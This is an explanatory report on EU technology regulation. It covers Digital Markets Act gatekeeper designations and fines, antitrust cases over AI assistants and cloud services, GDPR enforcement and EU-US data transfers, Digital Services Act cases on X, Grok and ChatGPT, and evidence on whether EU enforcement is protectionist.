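The DMA applies only to ten kinds of "core platform service", which include search engines, app stores and marketplaces, social networks, messaging, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the tests that a company must meet:

1. Its annual turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one.
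2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.
3. The service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company whose service meets the numerical tests must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate the company as a gatekeeper for that service, and the company has six months after that to comply. Meeting the tests creates a presumption that the company is a gatekeeper, which it can try to rebut. In February 2024, for example, the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing were not important gateways between businesses and their customers, despite their size. The Commission can also designate a company whose service falls short of the tests, after a market investigation.

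In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as gatekeepers, covering 22 of their services. It added Booking.com, based in the Netherlands, in 2024.

In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's gatekeeper designation for Marketplace, Facebook's section for selling goods, but upheld it for the messaging service Messenger. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), Meta had limited listings per user in July 2023, shortly before the designation. The Commission had relied on figures from the previous three years without explaining whether businesses still used Marketplace to reach customers. The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already taken Marketplace off its list in April 2025, after the number of business users fell below the threshold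 (Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026)).

A gatekeeper has about twenty duties for each designated service, although some apply only to certain kinds. The most important ones include:

- asking users for consent before combining their personal data from different services;
- letting businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere;
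- ranking its own services by the same criteria as everyone else's;
- letting users remove pre-installed apps, change default settings and install other app stores;
- giving rivals the same access to a phone's features as its own products have;
- sharing search data with rival search engines on fair terms.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The limit rises to 20 percent if the company breaks the same or a similar rule for the same service within eight years. If the Commission finds three breaches in eight years, it can open an investigation into "systematic non-compliance". After that investigation, it could order the company to sell part of its business or temporarily ban it from buying other companies.

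The Commission can also specify how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty. This procedure leads to no fine, but the instructions are binding. It addresses a weakness of the older cases, in which the company alone designed the remedy.

### The first fines and what changed for users

On 23 April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the DMA. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, the same type of conduct as in the Spotify case. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription. The Commission said that Meta also had to offer a free version that used less personal data.

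Apple then let developers link to outside offers but charged new commissions on the resulting sales, which reduced the developers' savings. In January 2026, Meta began offering European users a clearer choice of less personalised advertising.

On 23 July 2026, Google became the third company fined under the DMA. The fines were €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers on Google Play. Together they were the largest DMA penalty on one company, although Apple's €500 million remained the largest single fine, according to the legal-technology firm HaystackID. Washington threatened to retaliate.

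According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominent positions and better visuals than competing services. PPC Land reports that the Commission's full search decision covers nine Google services, including a browser-based solitaire game. This one DMA case covered a much wider range of services than the Shopping case had, and the fine came two years and four months after the investigation opened. On Google Play, the Commission accepted that Google could charge developers for connecting them with a customer for the first time, but it found that the fee was too high and lasted too long.

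Google's parent company earned over $400 billion in revenue the year before, so the €890 million fine was slightly less than one day's revenue. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called it "pocket change" in *Europe's €890 million Google Fine is 'Bare Minimum'*. Further penalties are a more serious threat. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, after which it can charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). For Google this would be up to about €48 million a day, so the daily penalties could exceed the fine in less than three weeks.

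Google had already begun testing new search layouts for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission described as substantial progress. But PPC Land (2026) reported that Google also said full compliance would force it to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from European search results. If Google is right, some users will need an extra click to find a price. That click would go to comparison sites, and the benefit to users would depend on whether those sites found them better offers. Google has an interest in making compliance look harmful, but a single results page can be more convenient than several competing ones.

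Other changes are more visible to users. Europeans with a new phone choose a browser from a list, iPhone owners can install app stores other than Apple's, and WhatsApp users can message people on a few smaller services. Use of the new app stores has been modest. Apple has held back some features from Europe, including a way to control an iPhone from a Mac, and blames the Act's requirement to open such features to rivals.

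### AI assistants and publishers' content

Competition authorities worry that companies with a dominant search engine, phone operating system or messaging app will use it to win the market for AI. The Commission has two antitrust cases on this under Article 102.

One case concerns WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to talk to customers, so that from January 2026 companies such as OpenAI could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots there, while Meta's own assistant remained. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

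On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continues. It can issue such "interim measures" if it has strong initial evidence of an abuse and the harm to competition would be serious and irreparable. It has rarely done so, and its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in almost two decades. The WhatsApp order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

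Meta said it would appeal. The company objects that OpenAI and other very large companies will get free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, since OpenAI can afford to pay. But the order also protects small developers, and Meta had allowed free access until it had its own assistant to promote. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

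The Commission probably used Article 102 here because the DMA does not clearly give chatbot makers a right to operate inside WhatsApp. WhatsApp is a designated messaging service, but the Act's duty to connect with other services covers rival messaging apps, and its duty to offer businesses fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks.

The other case began in December 2025, when the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses content from publishers and other media to train and provide AI services without fair payment, as SpaceDaily reported. Google's AI Overviews answer questions at the top of the search page, often with information from news sites, so readers may have no reason to visit those sites. Publishers could refuse to supply the content only by giving up some or all of their visibility in Google Search, which few can do without. The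 investigation also covers videos on YouTube, which Google owns. Google can use these videos for AI, but YouTube's terms forbid rival developers from doing so.

Publishers want to be paid and to be able to refuse AI uses of their content without disappearing from search. Google says its AI features help people find websites and that the complaint risks slowing a very competitive market. The outcome will depend largely on whether officials can show that Google can impose its terms only because it dominates search, since other AI developers also use publishers' content without paying. The Commission has no deadline for a decision. It can also act under the DMA, and in July 2026 it was discussing with Google how the ban on self-preferencing should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

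On 16 July 2026 the Commission gave Google two sets of instructions on how to meet its duties under the DMA. One set covers Android devices, which about 60 percent of EU users have, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From July 2027 these users should be able to wake a rival assistant with a spoken phrase, as they can with Google's, and let it act in other apps, for example to book a taxi. The other set requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive the data.

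These instructions could help a European chatbot maker as well as OpenAI, because Google's data on which results people choose is hard to copy. Privacy is the main difficulty. Search queries can identify a person even without a name attached, so the Commission requires several layers of anonymisation and lets Google check each recipient for security risks before sharing data. But the more thoroughly Google removes unusual queries, the less the data will help a rival, since a small search engine receives those queries least often.

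Android access also depends partly on Google's cooperation. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) found that the final instructions were more flexible than the Commission's April draft. Five of the phone features are now open only to assistants that pass Google's certification. Some control makes sense because an assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps could do a lot of damage, but certification also gives Google a say in which of its rivals can use these features.

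The Commission has so far brought AI assistants under the DMA mainly through other services, such as Android and Google Search. The Act lists virtual assistants as a core platform service, and its definition seems to fit a chatbot that can open apps or book a taxi better than one that only answers questions. The Commission designated no virtual assistants in 2023. OpenAI is worth far more than the Act's €75 billion threshold, but its assistant would also need enough European users and business users for three years in a row to be designated automatically. Otherwise, the Commission would have to open a market investigation. A fast-growing service such as ChatGPT, which launched in late 2022, can therefore become important before it meets the automatic test.

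### Cloud services

Cloud computing was on the Act's list from the start, but no provider met the thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore used market investigations, opened in November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority.

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission said that the two are the largest providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. AI strengthened the case for designation. The Commission said in its provisional view in June, *Commission reaches preliminary position that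 Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), that customers increasingly choose a cloud provider for its AI tools and partnerships, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the resulting demand within their own systems.

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon said it would appeal, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Google has 14 percent of the world cloud market, compared with 28 percent for AWS and 21 percent for Azure.

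The designation's likely effect is less clear. Kirkwood points to two duties that fit the cloud business well. One forbids a gatekeeper from making it harder for users to switch between software services on its platform, and the other requires it to let customers move their data continuously and in real time. A hospital could then, in principle, keep a live copy of its records with another provider and move if prices rose, but it would still have to rewrite any software that relied on the first provider's special features.

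The drafters wrote most of the other duties with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether these duties suit the cloud. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the investigation covers how well different clouds work together, customers' access to their data, product bundling and one-sided contract terms, and the Commission may decide that the rules need updating.

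## Privacy and online content rules

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA) protect the people who use a platform or whose data it holds, whereas competition law and the Digital Markets Act mainly protect its rivals and business customers. American companies have again faced most of the large GDPR and DSA cases.

### Enforcing the GDPR across borders

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. When a customer orders shoes online, for example, the shop may store her address to carry out the contract, and it keeps the invoice because tax law requires it to. It will normally need her consent to send her browsing history to advertisers. It can check her payment for signs of fraud under "legitimate interest", the most flexible basis, but only if it has a lawful aim, uses no more data than it needs,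 and can show that her rights do not outweigh its interests. The other two bases cover emergencies and public duties and seldom matter to technology companies.

If a company operates in several EU countries, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main European establishment leads the case. For Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote and can bind the lead authority. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

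A dispute over Meta's advertising went through all these steps. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. Meta argued that such advertising was part of its contract with users. The Irish authority accepted this argument in its draft decision and proposed only a modest fine, for explaining its data use poorly to users. Other authorities objected, the board rejected Meta's argument, and in January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million. Meta then made users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription, which led to its DMA fine in 2025.

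Privacy campaigners think the system is too slow and lets companies pick a friendly regulator. Ireland's authority had imposed over €4 billion in fines by mid-2025, the most of any authority. It had collected very little of that, because companies pay only after an Irish court confirms the fine. The board had also made it raise several fines, including one against WhatsApp in 2021, which went from at most €50 million to €225 million.

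Companies complain that the lead authority's judgment is rarely final. Meta relied on a legal basis that its lead authority was ready to accept, but was still fined. In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that limits most cross-border investigations to 15 months, which can be extended by a year in complex cases. It applies from April 2027 and should reduce delays, but authorities can still disagree about what the law means.

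### Data transfers to the United States

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, since companies could otherwise escape the rules by moving data abroad. The simplest legal route is an "adequacy decision", in which the Commission finds that another country protects data to an essentially equivalent standard. The Commission has adopted three such decisions for the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice has annulled the first two.

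In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb, asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused, and the case reached the Court of Justice. In October 2015 the court annulled Safe Harbour, the 2000 agreement that allowed such transfers. The Commission replaced it with the Privacy Shield in 2016, and the court annulled that too in July 2020. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not complain to an independent tribunal.

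The 2020 judgment left companies with standard contractual clauses, a template in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. Companies may use the clauses only if the recipient can keep that promise under its own country's law. Meta kept transferring data this way, and in May 2023 the Irish authority fined it €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine so far. The authority had planned only to order Meta to stop the transfers, but the board insisted on a fine as well. Meta never had to stop, because the Commission adopted a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, that July, before the order took effect.

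Meta could not have solved this problem itself because the court objected to American surveillance law. The Commission did not start the dispute and repeatedly tried to keep data flowing, but a private citizen and the judges blocked its efforts.

The new agreement limits what American intelligence agencies may collect and lets Europeans complain to a new Data Protection Review Court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises companies make. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the agreement, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal is pending.

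On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers*, noyb counted 259 places where the Commission's decision on EU-US data transfers relies on the FTC. The group argued that the FTC is no longer independent and asked the Commission to repeal the decision. The legal objection is strong, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority. In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), Max Noll suggests that the president could restore the FTC's independence in data matters by executive order, but thinks this is unlikely.

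The ruling's effect on complaints about surveillance is less clear. The review court exists only under an executive order by President Biden, which noyb says Trump could change at any moment. The IAPP opinion piece *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* argues that the ruling leaves this mechanism in place.

In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the agreement. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said in November that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned commercial oversight (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). More than 3,700 organisations were using the agreement by then. It remains in force unless the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice annuls it. Schrems was preparing a new challenge, and noyb expects such a case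 to take two to three years.

### Privacy law and AI models

Developers train chatbots on large amounts of internet text, much of it about people who never agreed to this use. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and no age checks, and it objected to the company's handling of a data breach ten days earlier. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the company promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

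The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) attributes the annulment almost entirely to a procedural point. Ireland had become the lead authority because OpenAI had opened an establishment there in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

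A company that opens an Irish office can therefore take a case away from a stricter regulator during an investigation. The rule makes sense because without it OpenAI could face 27 separate investigations, but it works only if the lead authority acts. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that Italy imposed in 2025 on the American maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. In July 2026 the Garante also fined Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Italy could act because the company seems to have had no establishment in the EU, and only companies with one get a lead authority.

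Regulators have delayed or interrupted some AI training on Europeans' posts. Meta planned to begin training its models on European adults' public posts in June 2024, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb complained in 11 countries, the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to wait, and Meta postponed the plan. That August, the same authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to suspend it.

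Ireland then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which the board adopted in December 2024. The board said a trained model can itself contain personal data. If a user could get it to reveal a private individual's phone number, for example, the GDPR would apply to the model as well as to the training data. A developer can call a model anonymous only if anyone trying to extract personal data from it would be very unlikely to succeed. The board accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training if the developer passes the same three-part test as the online shop. It also warned that unlawful training could make later use of the model unlawful, unless the developer had anonymized the model.

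Meta started training on the posts in May 2025, after telling users how to object. A German appeal court in Cologne had refused to stop it a few days earlier. The dispute delayed Meta by about 11 months and gave European users a clearer right to refuse, but they could use it only if they noticed the message and filled in the form.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The article was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Member states explicitly opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and a compromise text in May deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the Council of the EU restored the article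 in its negotiating position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states still rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the new article "digital expropriation" and argues that it would mostly benefit the American companies that already hold the most data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, notes that developers already rely on legitimate interest and that the article would mainly give them legal certainty. The article's effect depends largely on whether developers would still have to weigh people's rights against their own interests in each case, as the board's opinion requires. noyb fears that the article would presume the balance favours the developer. The article is not yet law, and Parliament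 expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and national laws, so a post that breaks German law may be legal in Sweden. The Act regulates how sites handle that content. A site that hosts users' posts must let people report illegal material, give reasons when it removes something and offer a way to appeal.

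Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, and the Commission supervises these companies directly. Every year they must assess "systemic risks" from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, health, elections and fundamental rights. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their work. They must also publish an archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

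The Commission can also accept binding promises instead of imposing a fine. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had not assessed beforehand whether the rewards might be addictive. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU less than four months later.

### X, Grok and ChatGPT

After a two-year investigation, the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. The Commission considered X's blue check mark deceptive because anyone could buy it, although it had once shown that X had verified an account. It also faulted X for keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but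 X is still asking the General Court to annul the fine.

A second investigation, which the Commission formally opened in January 2026, concerns more serious harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission's case was still open in early December. Ireland's privacy authority and French prosecutors are also investigating.

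Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a "related system" that the Act requires X to assess. The risk assessments depend heavily on the companies' honesty, because a platform can leave its most dangerous product out of the report and the omission may be discovered only after the harm is done. She therefore doubts that Europe needs new rules, such as the EU's recent ban on AI tools that undress people, as much as it needs to enforce the existing ones.

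On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT, the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox in the DSA's strictest tier. They must meet the tier's additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but treats it as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, as Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported.

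ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the designation does not settle how far the Act covers those conversations. A teenager may discuss suicidal thoughts with the chatbot, for example, without triggering a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system", the concept Vergnolle applies to Grok. They also expect researchers to use their new access to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources, which affects how many readers news sites get. The designation may give the Commission a second route to making OpenAI a gatekeeper, because the DMA covers search engines as well as virtual assistants.

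### The censorship dispute

American officials say that the DSA makes platforms suppress lawful speech. In July 2025 Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the law also affects Americans, because platforms tend to apply one set of moderation rules worldwide. Their report described a Commission workshop that used the phrase "we need to take back our country" in an example of illegal hate speech. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four European and British campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

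Breton himself had given the critics their best evidence by linking his power over a company to a political interview. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, he published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the DSA and warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said he had not cleared the letter with its president, and he resigned the next month.

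The Commission replies that the Act leaves the definition of illegal speech to national parliaments, does not require platforms to remove lawful posts, and gives users a right to appeal when a platform removes their posts. The X fine supports this defence, since all three breaches concerned transparency or deceptive design, and X could have complied without deleting any posts.

The critics have a stronger case on systemic risk. Companies must reduce harmful effects on elections and public debate, and lawful speech can have such effects. A company that faces a fine of up to 6 percent of its turnover may remove doubtful posts, and that pressure would not appear in any Commission decision. The DSA also requires platforms to respect freedom of expression when they reduce risks, but the Commission has not yet issued a decision showing how it would balance these duties.

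The US Justice Department joined X's court case in September 2026. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months. Its public statement relied more on jurisdiction than on free speech, accusing the Commission of regulating American companies "not present or operating" in its territory. This is a weak objection to the Digital Services Act as a whole, because the Act covers only services offered to people in the EU, and X runs its European business from Dublin. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence to put before the court.

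## Is European regulation protectionist?

The Justice Department's objection to the X fine is a recent version of the old accusation that Europe regulates technology companies because they are American. President Obama said in 2015 that Europeans' high-minded positions were sometimes "designed to carve out their commercial interests". President Trump announced a trade investigation into the EU's fines in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump says US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). As competition commissioner, Vestager said she had looked at her merger, antitrust and state aid cases and found "no U.S. bias".

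The accusation of protectionism can mean three things. The first is that lawmakers wrote the rules to weaken American firms or help European ones. Evidence for this would include what lawmakers said while drafting, and thresholds that follow nationality more closely than the problem they are supposed to solve. The second is that officials enforce neutral rules more harshly against American firms, which can be tested by comparing them with European firms in similar positions. The third is only that the burden is uneven, since rules for very large technology companies will fall mostly on American firms as long as most of those companies are American. Hardly anyone disputes the uneven burden, but critics often cite it as proof of protectionist intent or unequal enforcement, and it proves neither on its own.

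### Mergers

Mergers provide the best data on unequal treatment because companies must notify the Commission of every merger above a certain size that affects Europe, so officials cannot choose whom to examine. American politicians have complained of bias in merger decisions too. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Department of Justice had approved it. The US Treasury secretary called the decision "off the wall".

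The American legal scholars Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick tested this complaint in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* They examined the full record of more than 5,000 mergers that companies reported between 1990 and 2014, whereas earlier studies had used samples of 96 to 245. They coded details of each deal by hand, including the nationality of the buyer and target, and added information from about six other datasets.

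The three scholars mainly compared deals in which a non-EU company bought an EU one with other deals of similar value. They matched deals by value because officials challenge large mergers more often, so even fair officials would challenge foreign buyers more if those buyers tended to buy larger firms than Europeans did. They also ran dozens of regressions, statistical models that separate the effect of nationality from that of other features of a deal, with varying definitions and control variables. They found no test in which the Commission intervened more often, or more extensively, when a foreign or American company bought a European one. If anything, it was slightly less likely to challenge foreign buyers.

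The study's data would not include deals that companies never proposed because they expected a hostile reception. The data also end in 2014 and cover only mergers. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the three scholars said they were hesitant to draw broad conclusions about other areas of competition policy. But they noted that the same Commission department handles mergers and abuse cases, so a protectionist department would have to restrain itself only in mergers. That is possible, because the department must review every notified merger but chooses which dominant companies to investigate, and bias could enter through that choice.

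*Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2007) studied 290 mergers from 1990 to 2000 and found signs of protectionism. The more European rivals' shares fell when companies announced a merger, the more likely the Commission was to act against a foreign buyer. Rivals' shares should fall if a merger creates a stronger competitor, which should worry a regulator who wants to protect local firms. A regulator who cares about consumers should worry instead about mergers that let companies raise prices. Those mergers should lift rivals' shares, because rivals can usually raise their prices too.

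The same group later added 184 deals from 2001 to 2007, and the pattern disappeared. *Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) traced the change to 2002, when an EU court annulled three of the Commission's merger bans and criticised its economic analysis. The Commission then appointed a chief economist and set up internal panels to challenge its case teams. All three bans had stopped European buyers, so the court was correcting poor analysis rather than bias against Americans.

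These results are compatible with the larger study. In the 1990s, the Commission may have challenged foreign buyers no more often than others on average, but been harder on the few that threatened European rivals. The share-price method only works for companies listed on a stock exchange, so the later sample covers fewer than a tenth of the mergers notified in those years. But neither group of researchers found signs of bias in the more recent data.

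The Commission also rules against what European governments want, and the best-known example is the Siemens-Alstom case. Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France wanted to combine their train businesses to compete with CRRC, a much larger Chinese state-owned manufacturer. The Commission blocked the merger in February 2019 because it expected higher prices for signalling systems and very fast trains and saw little prospect of CRRC entering the European market soon. *The European and U.S. Approaches to Antitrust and Tech* (Coppola and Nazzini, 2020) cites the decision as proof that competition commissioners have been willing to stand up to the EU's two most powerful members.

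France and Germany reacted within weeks with a joint manifesto that called for looser merger rules. CSIS's *On the Rise* summed up their position as "big is fine if big is European". The Commission has since moved towards that position. In 2024 von der Leyen instructed Ribera, Vestager's successor, to take an approach "more supportive of companies scaling up in global markets". Bradford's *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (2023) warned against using merger control as industrial policy. Such a change would make her data on past decisions a poor guide to future ones.

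### Counting fines

Critics of the EU mainly cite fines as evidence of protectionism. The *Foreign Fines Tracker* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts fines on American technology companies by all foreign governments at $21.7 billion since 2018. It counts every fine above $1 million and adjusts the total when a court reduces or cancels one. But it records only fines on American firms, so it cannot show whether firms from other countries were treated better.

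*Is European Competition Law Protectionist?*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Oregon, examines the European Commission's antitrust decisions from 2004 to early 2019, excluding cartel cases. The Commission fined American companies €10.91 billion and European companies €1.17 billion, although European companies were involved in about twice as many decisions.

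Both organisations have donors with an interest in the answer. ITIF's supporters include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Google has also funded ICLE. The totals they give for fines rest largely on public decisions, so the funding matters more for how they interpret those totals. In 2019 ICLE concluded that the gap mostly reflected the Commission's focus on technology, where the large companies are American, and that it was hard to tell whether legitimate concerns or unconscious protectionism explained that focus.

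The share of fines paid by American companies is weak evidence of bias. Suppose 20 companies are large enough for the Commission to investigate, 16 American and four European, and each has a one-in-four chance of a fine over ten years. Fines depend on sales, and the American companies sell ten times as much, so an American company would pay €2 billion and a European one €200 million. On average, American companies would pay about 98% of the total without any bias. If officials were biased and fined American companies twice as often, that share would rise only to about 99%.

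| | No bias | American firms fined twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| American firms fined | 4 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| European firms fined | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| American share of all firms fined | 80% | 89% |
| American share of the money | 98% | 99% |

Unbiased officials would still collect 98 percent of fine revenue from American companies, and severe bias would raise that share by only about one percentage point. The proportion of each group's companies that are fined is a more useful measure, because severe bias would double it for the Americans, from 25 to 50 percent. Calculating it requires knowing how many companies of each nationality were large enough to be at risk of a fine. American firms certainly make up a high proportion of these, since only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, according to the Draghi report.

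*Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* (2025), given to the US Congress by ICLE's director of competition policy, comes closer to such a figure. It covers the 69 antitrust decisions, again excluding cartels, that the Commission had taken since March 2019. Nine of the 22 cases against American companies (41 percent) ended in a fine, compared with five of the 40 against EU companies (13 percent). Of the 32 cases that the Commission closed without action, 27 concerned European firms and two American ones. The fines totaled €6.6 billion for the American companies and €442 million for the European ones.

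This is the strongest statistical evidence of unequal treatment, but the closed cases include complaints that the Commission rejected, and many people complain about their national railway, postal service or energy supplier. A large number of weak complaints against European companies would lower their rate of fines without any favouritism. Auer does not compare cases of similar strength, so he cannot rule this out. He also no longer draws ICLE's cautious conclusion, and instead describes the pattern as protectionism in its effects, even without discriminatory intent. This is closer to saying that the burden is uneven than that the discrimination is deliberate.

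Auer's better argument is that European politicians lose almost no votes by fining American technology companies, because these companies employ few people in Europe. Apple employs about 22,000 people there, while the European car industry supports 13.8 million jobs. On this view, the Commission's focus on technology itself reflects bias, because officials pick the industry that cannot fight back politically.

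The cartel cases ICLE left out weaken this argument. In 2016 and 2017 the Commission fined a group of truck makers €3.8 billion for fixing prices, including €1 billion for Germany's Daimler. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. These companies belong to the industry Auer uses as his example of political strength. Coppola and Nazzini also point out that over half of the Commission's cases against single dominant firms in the two decades before 2020 concerned telecoms, finance, railways and electricity, where the dominant companies are usually European.

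The American share of EU competition fines depends heavily on whether cartel cases are counted. *Arbitrary & Abusive* (2025), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby and a critic of the EU, covers a decade of fines. American companies paid 96 percent of the €12.98 billion in fines for abuse of dominance. The Commission also imposed €9.56 billion in fines in 41 cartel cases, only one of which involved an American company. When both types of fines are counted, the American share falls to about 55 percent.

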